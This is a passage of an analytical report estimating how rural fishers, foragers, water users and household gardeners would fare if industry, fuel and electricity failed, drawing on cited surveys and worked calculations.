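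Existing nylon nets would last perhaps one to five years, depending on how hard people used them, and fishers could patch them with twine from abandoned trawl nets. After that they would have to spin cotton, hemp or palm fibre by hand, competing with people who needed the fibre for clothes and rope.

Traps would be less affected, because people can weave basket traps from bamboo or cane and build stone or brushwood fences that strand fish when the tide or a flood goes down. Traps also catch fish while their owners are weeding a field. Their main limitation is that they work only in certain places, mostly rivers, floodplains and sheltered shallows.

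### Keeping fish without ice

In tropical heat, fresh fish can spoil within 12 hours. On ice it keeps for two weeks or more, long enough to reach a city. Without ice, fishers would have to eat, sell or preserve each catch on the day they landed it.

Small-scale fishers already know how to preserve their catch without ice. Small fish dry in the sun in one to three days if the weather is dry, and lose about three quarters of their weight, which makes them easy to carry. Larger fish need to be split and salted, or smoked over a fire. FAO, Duke University and WorldFish report that around the African Great Lakes, dried fish is 1.3 to 1.8 times as important in the diets of rural households as in those of urban ones.

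Salt, firewood and dry weather limit how much fish people can preserve without ice. Heavy salting takes about 30 kilograms of salt for 100 kilograms of fish. Seawater holds around 35 grams of salt per litre, so a coastal family would have to evaporate some 860 litres to get it. The sun will do this on a dry coast, but not during the monsoon. Smoking works in wet weather but can use more than a kilogram of firewood for each kilogram of fish. Beetles and fly larvae attack badly dried fish, and a rainy week can ruin a whole batch.

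Even so, losing ice would be less serious than losing fuel. Drying and salting keep most of the protein and energy in the fish, and some of the best species for drying are also the most nutritious. A serving of dagaa, a finger-length fish from Lake Victoria that people eat whole, contains six times as much calcium as the same amount of Nile perch.

Fishers would find it harder to replace their buyers. Like herders, they would have to trade with nearby farmers, and sea cucumbers and lobsters would fetch very little in a village short of grain.

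### How much energy is in the catch?

The full study, WorldFish's *Illuminating Hidden Harvests*, measures catches as live weight, which includes heads, bones and guts. Assume that people eat 60 percent of this weight and that the edible part holds 1,200 kilocalories per kilogram, a reasonable average for a mixture of lean and oily fish. Then:

37.3 billion kg × 0.6 × 1,200 kcal/kg ≈ 26.9 trillion kcal a year, or about 74 billion a day

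At 2,100 kilocalories per person a day, that would feed 35 million people, or between 25 and 50 million across the confidence interval for the catch. Shared among all 8.2 billion people, the catch would provide 9 kilocalories each a day, compared with about 3,400 from the world's cereal harvest.

Nobody could live on this fish alone for long, either. A person would have to eat 1.75 kilograms of it a day, which contains around 315 grams of protein, more than the liver can safely process daily for weeks. People who live mainly on fish or game also need some starch or another source of fat, such as seal or whale blubber.

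The same catch would meet the protein needs of many more people than it could supply with enough calories. At 18 percent protein, it would provide 50 grams a day to about 220 million people. Divided among the 492 million people in fishing households, it would give each person 22 grams of protein a day, close to half of what they need, but only 150 kilocalories, or 7 percent of their energy needs. A family of five with that much fish would still need nearly all the maize in the food test.

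Estimates of food energy from subsistence fishing are even lower. Virdin and colleagues estimated that people in subsistence fishing households in 14 countries each had about 74 grams of fish a day from their own catch. That is 50 to 90 kilocalories, depending on how much of the fish is edible. Yet this fish supplied an average of about a quarter of the recommended intake of six important nutrients.

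*Nutrient supply from marine small-scale fisheries* (Viana, Zamborain-Mason and colleagues, 2023) estimates that small-scale fishing at sea provides about 17 percent of the nutrients people get from animal foods. Basurto and colleagues calculate that the whole small-scale catch could supply a fifth of the intake of six nutrients for 2.3 billion people living within 20 kilometres of a coast or large lake, if the fish reached all of them. This doesn't mean that fishing feeds 2.3 billion people.

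These figures describe today's catch. If we guess that boats with engines land 70 percent of it and would lose three quarters of that share without fuel, while everyone else caught as much as before, the total would fall to about 18 million tonnes. That would meet the energy needs of 17 million people or the protein needs of 105 million. If worn-out nets then halved the catch again, it would meet the energy needs of about 8 million. Hungry people who took up fishing would add to the catch at first, though they might soon deplete the nearest fishing grounds.

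### Pacific islands during the pandemic

Many Pacific countries closed their borders in early 2020, which ended tourism and cost many islanders their wages. Between May and October that year, researchers led by Caroline Ferguson held 609 interviews in 199 coastal villages across seven countries, from Palau to Tonga. Villages generally coped by growing, catching and sharing more of their own food. Communities in the countries that relied most on imported food were almost twice as likely to report food insecurity as those in the countries that relied on it least.

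This is encouraging, but cargo ships kept delivering rice, flour and fuel. A cyclone that year also damaged gardens and boats on some of the islands, where imported food proved critical. After a loss of industry, islands hit by a cyclone would not have those imports.

A much harsher case is Woleai, a Micronesian atoll with roughly 4.5 square kilometres of land, where American forces cut off about 6,500 Japanese troops in 1944. Fewer than 2,000 were alive at the surrender, and most of the others had died of hunger and disease. Air raids made fishing and gardening harder, but there were also far too many people for the land. A lagoon full of fish couldn't make up for the missing rice. Whether an island could feed its people would depend heavily on how much taro, breadfruit and coconut it grew per person.

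### Would fish stocks recover?

Large-scale fleets take about 55 million tonnes of fish a year. If they stopped, many stocks would probably grow. The best evidence comes from the two world wars, when fighting kept most trawlers out of the North Sea. When the trawlers returned, they caught more and bigger fish per day than before. Similarly, reserves that ban fishing often hold several times as much fish by weight as the waters around them.

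Fish stocks have room to recover. FAO now classes only 62.4 percent of them as biologically sustainable, according to the fisheries certifier MSC (2026). Small, fast-breeding fish such as sardines could recover within a few years, and people can catch them from small boats and dry them. West African fishers, who compete with industrial ships for sardinella, might gain the most.

Recovery isn't guaranteed, though. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, and three decades later the stock was still far below its former size. Much of what the large fleets now catch also lives too far offshore for canoes to reach. Inland fishers could expect almost no benefit, because small-scale fishing already takes nearly the whole freshwater catch and hungry people from nearby towns would soon fish the same lakes and rivers.

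## How many people still live by hunting and gathering?

Probably no more than a few hundred thousand people still live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food, though nobody has published a reliable world total. Perhaps a million or more others belong to peoples who foraged until recently but now also farm, trade, work for wages or receive government support. Foragers depend less on industry than almost any farmer, herder or fisher. Some avoid outsiders altogether, so a distant power failure might hardly affect them. But foraging needs so much land per person that very few others could take it up.

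### What the counts include

Most published counts are of peoples rather than individuals. In the introduction to a book about hunter-gatherers and their neighbours, Ikeya and Hitchcock (2016) list at least 150 hunter-gatherer peoples in Asia, 200 in Africa and 90 in South America. The African and South American totals include peoples who gave up foraging fairly recently. Some groups, such as the Mlabri of Laos and Thailand, have only a few hundred members, while the Baka of Central Africa number more than 70,000.

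It is often unclear which peoples count as hunter-gatherers. Hitchcock (2021) reports in *Characteristics of Hunter-gatherers in Asia* that 20 to 33 of the 110 Indigenous peoples the Philippine government recognises identify as hunter-gatherers. Many Asian foragers also grow some crops. Hitchcock thinks Asia has more hunter-gatherers than any other part of the world, but many groups there are small, such as the 10,000 Agta in the Philippines and the 3,000 to 4,000 Orang Rimba in Indonesia.

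The largest count is for the forest peoples of Central Africa, whom outsiders call Pygmies and who include the Baka and Batwa. *First estimate of Pygmy population in Central Africa reveals their plight*, a notice from the forestry research centre CIFOR, puts their number at up to 920,000. Ikeya and Hitchcock put the Batwa at 1.1 percent of the population of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which was roughly 80 million at the time. That would mean about 880,000 Batwa in that country alone, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile. Neither shows how many of these people still live mainly from the forest.

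About 1,100 Hadza live in northern Tanzania, and Survival International, a group that campaigns for Indigenous peoples, says that only 300 to 400 of them still live mainly by foraging. If the same were true of roughly a third of 920,000 Central Africans, around 300,000 of them would be foragers. This is probably too high, because many forest peoples there eat a lot of food from farms.

Much larger figures also circulate. In *Hunters and Gatherers in the Twenty-First Century*, Kramer and Codding cite an estimate that hunter-gatherers were 1 percent of the world's population by the 1960s, or more than 30 million people. This looks like a mistake, because *Man the Hunter*, the 1968 book they cite, gave 1 percent for the year 1500 and 0.001 percent for 1960, which is about 30,000 people.

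### What foragers eat and what they buy

Groups classed as hunter-gatherers can depend on industry to very different degrees. Kramer and Codding place the Pumé of Venezuela at one extreme, with no medical or economic support and almost no contact with markets. The Pumé have had access to manioc, a starchy root crop, for hundreds of years without relying more on farming. The Inuit and Australia's Martu are at the other extreme, with state programmes and some paid jobs. The Hadza are in between.

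Hadza foragers got over 95 percent of their calories from wild food, according to a 2012 study of their energy use led by the anthropologist Herman Pontzer. They ate tubers, berries, game, baobab fruit and honey, and hunted with bows rather than guns. They get some goods from outside, including cooking pots, knives and the nails that men hammer into arrowheads. But they eat so little bought food that they could manage without flour, and they could salvage nails from abandoned buildings for a very long time.

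In the Canadian Arctic, by contrast, surveys from the 1990s by the nutritionist Harriet Kuhnlein and her colleagues found that wild food supplied between 10 and 36 percent of the energy that Indigenous adults ate, depending on the region. Most of the rest came from shops. Hunters now rely on rifles, ammunition, snowmobiles and outboard motors, so if supplies stopped, they would bring home less wild food just as the shops ran out of flour and sugar. Some still have the skills to hunt without fuel, but the game within walking distance probably could not feed a settlement of a thousand people.

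In tropical forests, foragers often trade meat and honey for crops. Ikeya and Hitchcock describe a major debate among anthropologists about whether people could live in rainforests without farmed starch. Sceptics argue that wild starch is too scarce and that game and fish are too lean to replace it. Their critics point to wild yams in parts of Central Africa. If the sceptics are right, some forest peoples could not feed themselves by foraging alone. They could still eat if neighbouring farmers had cassava to spare, and many of those farmers use few industrial inputs.

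Trade for tools is also much older than modern industry. Hitchcock notes that Asian foragers have exchanged forest products for pottery, metal tools and crops for hundreds of years. The Raute of Nepal hunt monkeys and carve wooden bowls, which they trade for cloth and metal tools. Some foragers in India work as blacksmiths for other people, so they would have a skill that many farming villages lack.

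### Counting uncontacted peoples

The most isolated foragers are among the uncontacted peoples, who avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, listing West Papua separately from Indonesia, which governs it. About 95 percent are in the Amazon, including 124 in Brazil, and eight are in Asia and the Pacific.

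Investigators rarely meet the uncontacted people they count. They photograph communal houses and clearings from aircraft, and search the forest for footprints, abandoned shelters, traps and hunting trails. In 1998 Brazil fully recognised the Massaco territory for an uncontacted people whom no outsider had yet seen. For groups that were not already widely known, Survival International required either government-verified evidence or well-tested direct accounts from at least two sources. Some of the signs are gardens, so a few uncontacted groups may farm part-time rather than live only by foraging.

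The total of 196 mixes two kinds of unit. Brazil counts each group separately, even when several probably belong to the same people, while most other countries count whole peoples. Eight uncontacted Yanomami groups in Brazil therefore count as eight, but as many as five in Venezuela count as one. Survival International's total was 70 in 2000, and the increase since then mostly reflects better evidence. Unconfirmed reports could bring the total to 225.

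Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, has in recent years listed 114 reports of isolated groups, close to Survival International's figure for the country, but confirmed only 28 of them. EBSCO's reference article *Uncontacted peoples* (2025) gives a figure of one to two hundred groups worldwide and describes their total population as unknown.

Everyone who publishes such figures may have an interest in the result. Survival International campaigns to protect these peoples' land, while a mining company working on the territory of the Hongana Manyawa in Indonesia claimed in 2023 that uncontacted peoples don't really exist. Survival International also makes at least one obvious mistake. It gives the area of a region on the Brazil-Peru border that holds about 26 groups as 162 square kilometres, but the Javari Valley territory, which is only part of that region, covers about 85,000 square kilometres.

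The number of people is even less certain than the number of groups. The largest known uncontacted people, the Mashco Piro of Peru, number about 750, and the uncontacted Hongana Manyawa about 500. Some groups have only a few survivors. If the average were 50, the 196 groups would have about 10,000 members. Even if every group were as large as the Mashco Piro, the total would be 147,000.

The best-known case is the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, which is about the size of Manhattan. Indian census-takers watching from boats counted 39 people in 2001 and 15 in 2011, but they could count only those who came into view. Most estimates range from 50 to 200. The Sentinelese have driven off visitors for well over a century, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary who landed there.

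Two days after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, an Indian Coast Guard helicopter flew over North Sentinel Island and found no sign that the wave had harmed its people. One man aimed an arrow at the aircraft. The Sentinelese evidently need no relief supplies or trade, though they probably make some blades from metal salvaged from shipwrecks.

Most other uncontacted peoples also have metal tools, which they find, trade for or take from villages. In Acre, Brazil, the Huni Kuin built a house where they leave tools, metal pans and bananas for their uncontacted neighbours. Losing these goods would be inconvenient but probably not fatal, since these peoples already get most of their food without outsiders and would have years to adapt as the blades wore out.

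### Disease, logging and roads

Isolation protects foragers from failures elsewhere but leaves them vulnerable to infection. Survival International says disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. Influenza or measles can make nearly everyone in a group ill at once, because nobody has had it before, and then few are well enough to hunt, fetch water or nurse the others.

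The 80 percent figure comes from a campaign group, but scholars also find heavy losses. In a 2014 study of 238 Indigenous populations in Brazil, Marcus Hamilton and his colleagues found that deaths rose sharply during and soon after contact, and that most populations were growing again within a decade. The study covered only peoples who survived, so it overstates how common recovery was.

Some groups try to keep disease out. The Shompen of Great Nicobar Island, most of whom refuse contact, keep separate houses about 50 metres from their main camps, where members who have met outsiders wait until they seem healthy. When an Indian government team tried to go past these houses, the Shompen threw spears at them. Such precautions would also make sense if industry were lost, because hungry townspeople might carry infections into the forest.

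The main danger to hunter-gatherers now is the loss of land. Survival International estimates that logging threatens nearly 65 percent of uncontacted groups and mining more than 40 percent, while government roads, dams and similar projects threaten at least 38 groups. It warns that more than 90 groups could disappear within ten years. This is a forecast by a campaign group, but other sources describe the same pressures. CIFOR expects road building and deforestation to increase the threat to Central Africa's forest peoples. In Borneo, the Bakun Dam forced many Penan to settle.

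Hunters can lose their food even where they keep some of their land. Until about thirty years ago, Hadza men often hunted zebra, giraffe and buffalo. As herders moved onto Hadza land, most of the large animals became scarce, and the men now mainly hunt smaller ones such as dik-dik, an antelope not much bigger than a hare.

Losing industry would stop most commercial logging and mining, which would help the remaining foraging groups. It would not bring back groups that had already died out or moved to towns, so there would be fewer foragers to survive a collapse in 2060 than one today.

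### Why foraging could not feed many more people

Foragers need far more land than farmers because they eat only a small part of what grows on it. *Reconstructing the biogeography of a hunter-gatherer planet using machine-learning*, a 2021 preprint, estimates that the Earth would hold 6.1 million people, plus or minus 2 million, if foragers like those anthropologists have studied lived everywhere. That is less than a thousandth of today's population. Most of these foragers would live in the tropics and near coasts.

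If 6.1 million people were spread over about 135 million square kilometres of ice-free land, each would have 22 square kilometres. A family of five would need 110 square kilometres, or 11,000 hectares, compared with 0.86 hectares for the maize-growing family in the earlier calculation.

Historical estimates give a similar density. Lee and Daly write in *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Hunters and Gatherers* that hunters occupied a third of the globe in 1500, including Australia and most of North America. If they were 1 percent of some 350 million people, as *Man the Hunter* estimated, there were about 14 square kilometres for each hunter.

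The land each forager needs varies widely. Foragers in the Australian desert needed roughly 100 square kilometres per person, the Hadza need 3 or 4, and peoples on the salmon-rich coast of north-western North America often needed less than 1. Even if all the world's land were as productive as Hadza country, it could support only about 40 million foragers, or half a percent of humanity.

Some groups today live at higher densities only because they don't live on wild food alone. About 1,200 Orang Rimba live in the 605 square kilometres of Bukit Duabelas National Park in Sumatra. That is about two people per square kilometre, over 40 times the average in the 2021 model. They could hardly live at that density without farmed or bought food.

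Estimates of carrying capacity also depend on technology and wildlife. *How Many Hunter Gatherer Can Earth Support*, an online summary, mentions another estimate of about 10 million that leaves out seafood and advanced food storage. Including them would raise the total, since a village that can dry a whole salmon run can feed itself through the winter. The 2021 model, on the other hand, takes its densities from societies that often hunted where there was more game than there is today. Rifles would help new hunters at first, but the hunters would deplete the game sooner.

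Eating all the world's wild land mammals would feed humanity for less than one day. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that these animals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total. If people could eat 55 percent of that weight, at 1,500 kilocalories per kilogram, the meat would provide 16.5 trillion kilocalories. Humanity needs about 17 trillion a day.

Most people also lack the knowledge to forage. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether a collapse of civilisation could cause human extinction, describes explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 fit, well-supplied men of the Franklin expedition died in the Canadian Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did.

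Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after living largely on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases Aboriginal people ground into flour. They probably prepared it wrongly, leaving in an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in and fed him. Foragers might also take in and feed a few lost townspeople, but they could not feed a whole town.

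## Who can get drinking water without electricity?

Roughly 1.4 to 1.9 billion people, about half of all rural people, probably drink from a source that needs no electric or diesel pump. Most of the others could probably walk to a river, pond or open well, though the water might make them ill. In the first season, fewer rural households would therefore fail for lack of water than for lack of food. Access to water would get worse over the next few years, especially in Africa, as hand pumps wore out.

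### Where rural people get their water

The best global figures come from the WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000–2024* (2025). The table shows the share of rural people using each type of source in 2024.

| Region | Rural people | Piped | Other improved | Unprotected wells and springs | Surface water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
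| Sub-Saharan Africa | 700 million | 23% | 47% | 21% | 9% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 1.3 billion | 43% | 54% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 870 million | 59% | 34% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 120 million | 80% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| World | 3.5 billion | 49% | 41% | 7% | 3% |

About 95 million rural people drink from rivers, lakes, ponds and canals, and 240 million use unprotected wells and springs (the last two columns). Nearly all of them would still get their water the same way if the power failed.

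"Other improved" sources include boreholes, protected wells and springs, rainwater, and bottled or delivered water. A spring or a rain tank needs no power, but a borehole may have a hand, electric or diesel pump. The report's regional tables don't separate boreholes from the other sources or distinguish types of pump. Delivered water would stop when the trucks ran out of fuel. In rural Turkmenistan, 56 percent of people relied on tanker trucks in 2019.

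Piped water also needs electricity in some places but not in others. In the hills of Nepal or Bhutan, a pipe often runs downhill from a spring to the village and needs no pump. On a plain, people have to lift the water into a tank first, usually with an electric pump.

### How a hand pump works

The simplest hand pump has its piston at ground level. Raising the piston lowers the pressure in the pipe, and the atmosphere pushes water up from the well. Atmospheric pressure can support a column of water only about 10.3 metres high, and leaks reduce the practical limit to around 7 metres.

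Pumps for deeper water have the piston at the bottom of the pipe, below the water level, connected to the handle by joined steel rods. When the user pushes the handle down, the piston rises and lifts all the water above it. When the piston sinks, a valve inside it opens to let more water through, while a second valve below it stops the water in the pipe from draining back into the well.

The weight of the water limits how deep such a pump can reach. The India Mark II, one of the two most common designs in Africa, has a cylinder about 6.35 centimetres wide. At a depth of 45 metres, the water above the piston weighs about 140 kilograms. The handle multiplies the user's force roughly eightfold, so the user must push with about 18 kilograms of force, plus some more to lift the rods. At 100 metres, the user would have to push with about 40 kilograms, which is more than most people can keep up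 for long. Standard pumps therefore reach about 45 or 50 metres. Some heavier designs with narrower cylinders reach 80 metres or more, but deliver less water.

Within that range, pumping drinking water takes little work. An adult who can lift 10 cubic metres a day from a depth of 10 metres for irrigation could lift a family's 100 litres from 30 metres in about 11 minutes.

### Africa's hand pumps

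Almost 200 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, or 18.5 percent of the population, get their drinking water mainly from about 700,000 hand pumps, according to Ask for Water's *Stop the Rot III* (2022). The share is highest in Malawi, South Sudan, Zimbabwe, Guinea and Burkina Faso, at 42 to 61 percent. allAfrica's *Handpumps Bring Water to Rural African Communities, but Many Are Broken* gives an older figure of 184 million users, which Mvongo, a doctoral student in Cameroon, attributes to a 2015 publication.

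These totals imply about 285 people per pump. At 20 litres each a day, they would need 5.7 cubic metres, which takes about ten hours to pump from a depth of 30 metres. A village pump could therefore supply many extra people from a nearby town only if everyone used much less, perhaps 5 litres a day each for drinking and cooking.

About a quarter of the pumps are out of order at any time, according to a 2019 study by Foster and others. The study is cited in *Sustainable Rural Water Services for All in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a brief from UPGro, an African groundwater research programme. In 2009 the Rural Water Supply Network, an association of water specialists, put the share at 36 percent, ranging from 10 to 65 percent between countries. Pumps may have become more reliable since then, or the newer data may be better. The allAfrica article reports at least 100,000 broken pumps out of 500,000 to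 1.3 million. That would be a minimum of 8 to 20 percent, depending on the total number of pumps, which is too uncertain to calculate a precise rate.

A quarter also understates how many pumps provide poor service. UPGro warns that many pumps that produce some water have low yields, break down often or supply dirty water. The British Geological Survey's *New research could help provide a more reliable water supply for millions* (2026) also reports frequent breakdowns and long repair times. These failures happen even though factories are still making parts and mechanics can still get fuel for their motorbikes.

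### How long would pumps last without spare parts?

The rubber or leather seals around the piston usually wear out first, often within one to three years on a busy pump. Handle bearings tend to last longer. Rods and pipes can last a decade or more, but acidic groundwater can rust through galvanised steel in a year or two. The Rural Water Supply Network calls early corrosion widespread in sub-Saharan Africa but describes the evidence as limited and largely anecdotal. Ask for Water (2022) recommends research into whether early corrosion happens in every country in the region.

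The table gives a rough estimate of how fast hand pumps would fail. It assumes that 75 percent work at the start, that breakdowns happen at random and that nobody can repair a pump once it needs a new part. The last row assumes that people can make some seals and take parts from dead pumps, which doubles the average time before a pump fails for good.

| Average time until a pump fails for good | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
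|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 3 years | 54% | 28% | 14% |
| 6 years, with improvised and salvaged parts | 63% | 45% | 33% |

The three-year row seems most plausible for villages that could find no parts. Half the pumps working at the start would then stop within about two years.

Whether a village could do better depends largely on the pump's design. Africa's two most common pumps are the India Mark II and the Afridev. Users can pull the Afridev's piston up through the pipe with simple tools, but on an India Mark II they normally have to lift out the whole pipe, which takes several people and special equipment. The main bearing of Zimbabwe's Bush Pump is a hardwood block, and a carpenter can make a new one. The Vergnet, probably Africa's third most common pump, has an underground rubber sleeve that stretches to push water up, and no village workshop could make a replacement.

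A rope pump would be easier to keep going. A wheel pulls a loop of rope up through a pipe, and rubber discs along the rope carry the water. People can cut the discs from old tyres and make the wheel from scrap. Rope pumps work well down to about 30 metres, but they are far less common than the factory-made designs.

People could also get water from a borehole after its pump had failed. Villagers would first have to pull out the pump, then lower a length of plastic pipe with a flap valve at the bottom on a rope, because an ordinary bucket won't fit. A pipe 8 centimetres wide and a metre long holds 5 litres. Dirt from the rope would get into the water. Drawing water this way for 285 people would be slow, but it would provide enough to drink.

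Where nobody thought of this, people would do what they do now when a pump breaks. According to the Royal Geographical Society, they either use an unsafe source or spend hours walking to the next working pump. About 199 million rural people worldwide already spend more than half an hour on each trip to an improved source.

### Shallow wells in South Asia

In rural Bangladesh, 96 percent of people use improved sources other than piped water, mostly tube wells with a hand pump. In much of the country, groundwater is close enough to the surface for a simple suction pump. Local foundries cast these pumps from iron, and a householder can replace the leather or plastic seal in a few minutes. Most families have water at home, so a broken pump affects a few households instead of a whole village.

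These wells would probably last longer without industry than Africa's deeper ones. Their main weakness is that in some districts the water drops out of reach during the dry season, partly because farmers pump so much for irrigation. If the irrigation pumps stopped, hand pumps there would work for more of the year.

Many better-off households in South Asia have added small electric pumps to their tube wells. Where the water is shallow, they could put a hand pump back on the same pipe. Someone would have to find or cast enough hand pumps, but millions of old ones are still in use nearby.

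### Village taps that need power

Many Indian and Chinese villages have moved to piped water recently. The WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme estimates that the share of rural people with piped water rose from 41 to 49 percent in India between 2015 and 2024, and from 57 to 74 percent in China. The number of rural people with piped water grew by about 80 million in India but hardly changed in China, because so many people there had left the countryside. The Indian government, which began a programme in 2019 to give every rural home a tap, claims much higher coverage of around four in five households.

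In a typical scheme on flat land, an electric pump fills a raised tank, and gravity carries the water to the houses. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has a full 30-cubic-metre tank when the power fails. At India's target of 55 litres per person a day, the tank would empty in about 13 hours. If the villagers closed the pipes at once and shared out 5 litres per person a day, the water would last six days.

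Piped water spares women hours of carrying and is usually cleaner, but it can make a village more dependent on electricity. Contractors sometimes replace the hand pump on a good borehole with an electric one, and open wells silt up or become rubbish pits once nobody uses them. A village that lost power soon after getting taps might still have its old hand pumps, but after twenty years it might have neither the pumps nor anyone who could repair them.

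Unreliable taps give people a reason to keep a second source of water. In a 2019 survey in Nepal, 92 percent of tube-well users had water when they needed it, compared with 77 percent of households with piped water at home and 56 percent of those using public taps. In Afghanistan, even unprotected wells were more reliable than taps. People with better piped service would have less reason to keep a second source, so the villages with the best service might be the least prepared to lose it.

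### Solar pumps

Solar pumps would keep some piped schemes running. Lifting 20 litres a day for each of 2,000 people from a depth of 50 metres takes about 5.5 kilowatt-hours of useful energy, which requires around 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity because of losses in the pump and motor. About seven large solar panels would provide this on a day with the equivalent of five hours of full sun.

The panels could last more than 20 years, and people could salvage others from roofs. The motor or its electronic controller would probably fail sooner, often within five to ten years, and a village smith couldn't make either. Lightning, or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation in the upper atmosphere, could destroy the controller much earlier. At Africa's average number of users per hand pump, the same 2,000 people would need about seven pumps, which would be unlikely to all fail on the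 same day. A solar scheme with one old hand pump kept in repair would be safer than either alone.

### Water too deep for hand pumps

In parts of Rajasthan, northern China, Jordan and the Sahel, the usable water is too deep for an ordinary hand pump. Nobody seems to have counted the people who live above this deep water and have no other source nearby. Without electricity, they would be among the first rural people to run out.

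Some people could still draw enough drinking water from deep wells without electricity. In the Sahel, people use donkeys and camels to haul water from hand-dug wells 60 metres deep or more. But these wells take months to dig, so they would help only where they already existed. People elsewhere would have to collect rainwater or move away.

Part of this problem would ease with time, because groundwater levels would rise in many places without irrigation pumping. India pumps about 245 cubic kilometres of groundwater a year, nearly nine tenths of it for irrigation. At 20 litres a day each, its rural people need under 7 cubic kilometres a year. But water levels would often rise too slowly to help anyone in the first few years.

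### How many rural people have a source that needs no power?

The opening estimate combines the global figures with guesses about how many sources in each group work without power.

| Current source | Rural people | Assumed share needing no power | People with such a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface water | 95 million | 100% | 95 million |
| Unprotected wells and springs | 240 million | 100% | 240 million |
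| Other improved sources | 1.4 billion | 60–85% | 0.9–1.2 billion |
| Piped water | 1.7 billion | 10–20% | 0.2–0.3 billion |
| Total | 3.5 billion | 40–55% | 1.4–1.9 billion |

A good survey of pump types in India and Pakistan could change this total by a few hundred million people. The total also applies only to the first weeks, before hand pumps begin to fail.

The number of people who could find some water is higher. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* that water and other non-food needs could be met for nearly everyone in the short and medium term after a worldwide electrical failure. That seems right for most villages in wet regions, where people lived for centuries before electric pumps. In large cities and on dry plains, it would depend on people organising quickly, and a technically possible solution may still come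 too late for someone who has had no water for three days.

### Having water and having safe water

Many rural people already drink contaminated water. Worldwide, 60 percent of rural people use an improved source free from faecal bacteria and the main chemical contaminants, according to the WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme, based on data covering two thirds of the rural population. Since 90 percent have an improved source, about a third of those people drink contaminated water from it. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, only 24 percent have an uncontaminated improved source, and about two thirds of people with an improved source drink contaminated water from it.

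Much of the contamination happens after people collect the water. In Bangladesh, 61 percent of people had a source free from *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, but only 19 percent had clean water by the time they drank it. In Malawi the share fell from 40 to 7 percent. Dirty hands, cups and storage pots are likely causes. Households that lost their tap and had to carry water would face the same problem.

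Boiling kills germs but uses a lot of firewood, and people often let the water become dirty again. In Tuvalu, where more than half the population reported boiling their water, the share with clean water rose only from 9 percent at the source to 16 percent in the home. Boiling does not remove arsenic, which occurs naturally in many Bangladeshi tube wells. But arsenic usually takes years to cause serious illness, so a family with no other source would be better off drinking the water.

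City dwellers could face epidemics once treatment plants failed. People who already drink untreated water would lose less protection, and they have partial immunity to some local infections, though their young children do not. Rural Indians would be somewhere in between. The share of rural Indians with an uncontaminated improved source rose from 65 to 88 percent between 2015 and 2024, and some of that gain depends on pumps and chlorine.

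## Can household gardens replace a failed food supply?

There is no well-documented case of a modern city or country feeding itself from gardens alone. In the cases below, gardens supplied between about 1 and 12 percent of the food energy people needed, while most of their bread, rice and other staples came from farms, shipments or aid. A household could live mainly on its own potatoes, but at an average yield each person would need nearly 700 square metres of land, plus enough stored food to last until the first harvest. Some village households have that much land, but few city households do.

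### Russia's household plots in the 1990s

Russia is the largest test, because about half of its urban households grew food while the economy collapsed. Average money incomes fell by about two thirds between 1990 and the end of 1998, and many employers paid wages late or not at all. *The Myth of the Urban Peasant* (Clarke, Varshavskaya and colleagues) reports that 58.3 percent of all households had a plot of land in 1994, compared with 21 percent in Moscow and 27 percent in St Petersburg. The plots were small, with a median of 600 square metres in towns and 1,500 in the countryside, according to a later book chapter, *The Russian dacha and the myth of the urban peasant*.

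Official statistics make these plots look very productive. FAO reports that households grew 91 percent of Russia's potatoes and 80 percent of its vegetables in 1998, but only 1 percent of its cereals. A politician quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Copes With Crisis in Agriculture* claimed that everyone in Russia grew their own food and would starve otherwise.

But the official category combined city gardens with rural smallholdings, many of which fed their animals on fodder from the former collective farms. A survey of what households ate puts the 1996 shares lower, at 73 percent of potatoes and 59 percent of vegetables. City families grew only 8 percent of their food by value in 1998, compared with 40 percent for rural families.

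Household plots also supplied only a small share of food energy. Russians got over 40 percent of their calories from cereals and only 3 to 4 percent from vegetables and fruit. In 1999 the food supply included 118 kilograms of potatoes and 86 of vegetables per person. FAO counts 670 kilocalories in a kilogram of potatoes, and 250 is a fair estimate for mixed vegetables. If households grew the shares of these crops reported in official statistics, their potatoes and vegetables provided about 245 kilocalories per person a day. The survey's lower figures give about 160. These amounts were 7 to 9 percent of the calories people ate, averaged over town and country. Fruit, eggs, milk and meat from the plots would add to this.

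In a 1998 survey of four cities by Clarke's team, the average household with a plot spent 860 hours a year working on it. Most people also had to travel to their plots. The return journey took about 90 minutes in two of the cities and almost four hours in a satellite city of Moscow.

### Did the plots keep Russians alive?

Clarke and colleagues think the plots did little to keep poor city dwellers fed. The households with the lowest incomes were the least likely to grow their own potatoes, and owning a car or motorbike more than doubled the odds that a household grew them. Families with a plot spent as much on food as families without one, and still bought nearly all their bread, meat and milk. Clarke's team concluded that gardening was mainly a leisure activity, and at best inefficient insurance for households that were already fairly secure.

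Southworth (2006) disagreed in *The Dacha debate*, using surveys that followed urban households from 1994 to 2003. Households took up gardening after their economic troubles began, and their harvests were worth more than they cost to grow. This is better evidence about motives than a single survey, which can't show whether the hardship or the gardening came first. Braun, Qaim and Seeth (2000) also found, in *Poverty, subsistence production, and consumption of food in Russia*, that growing food was an important way for most households to cope with failing markets.

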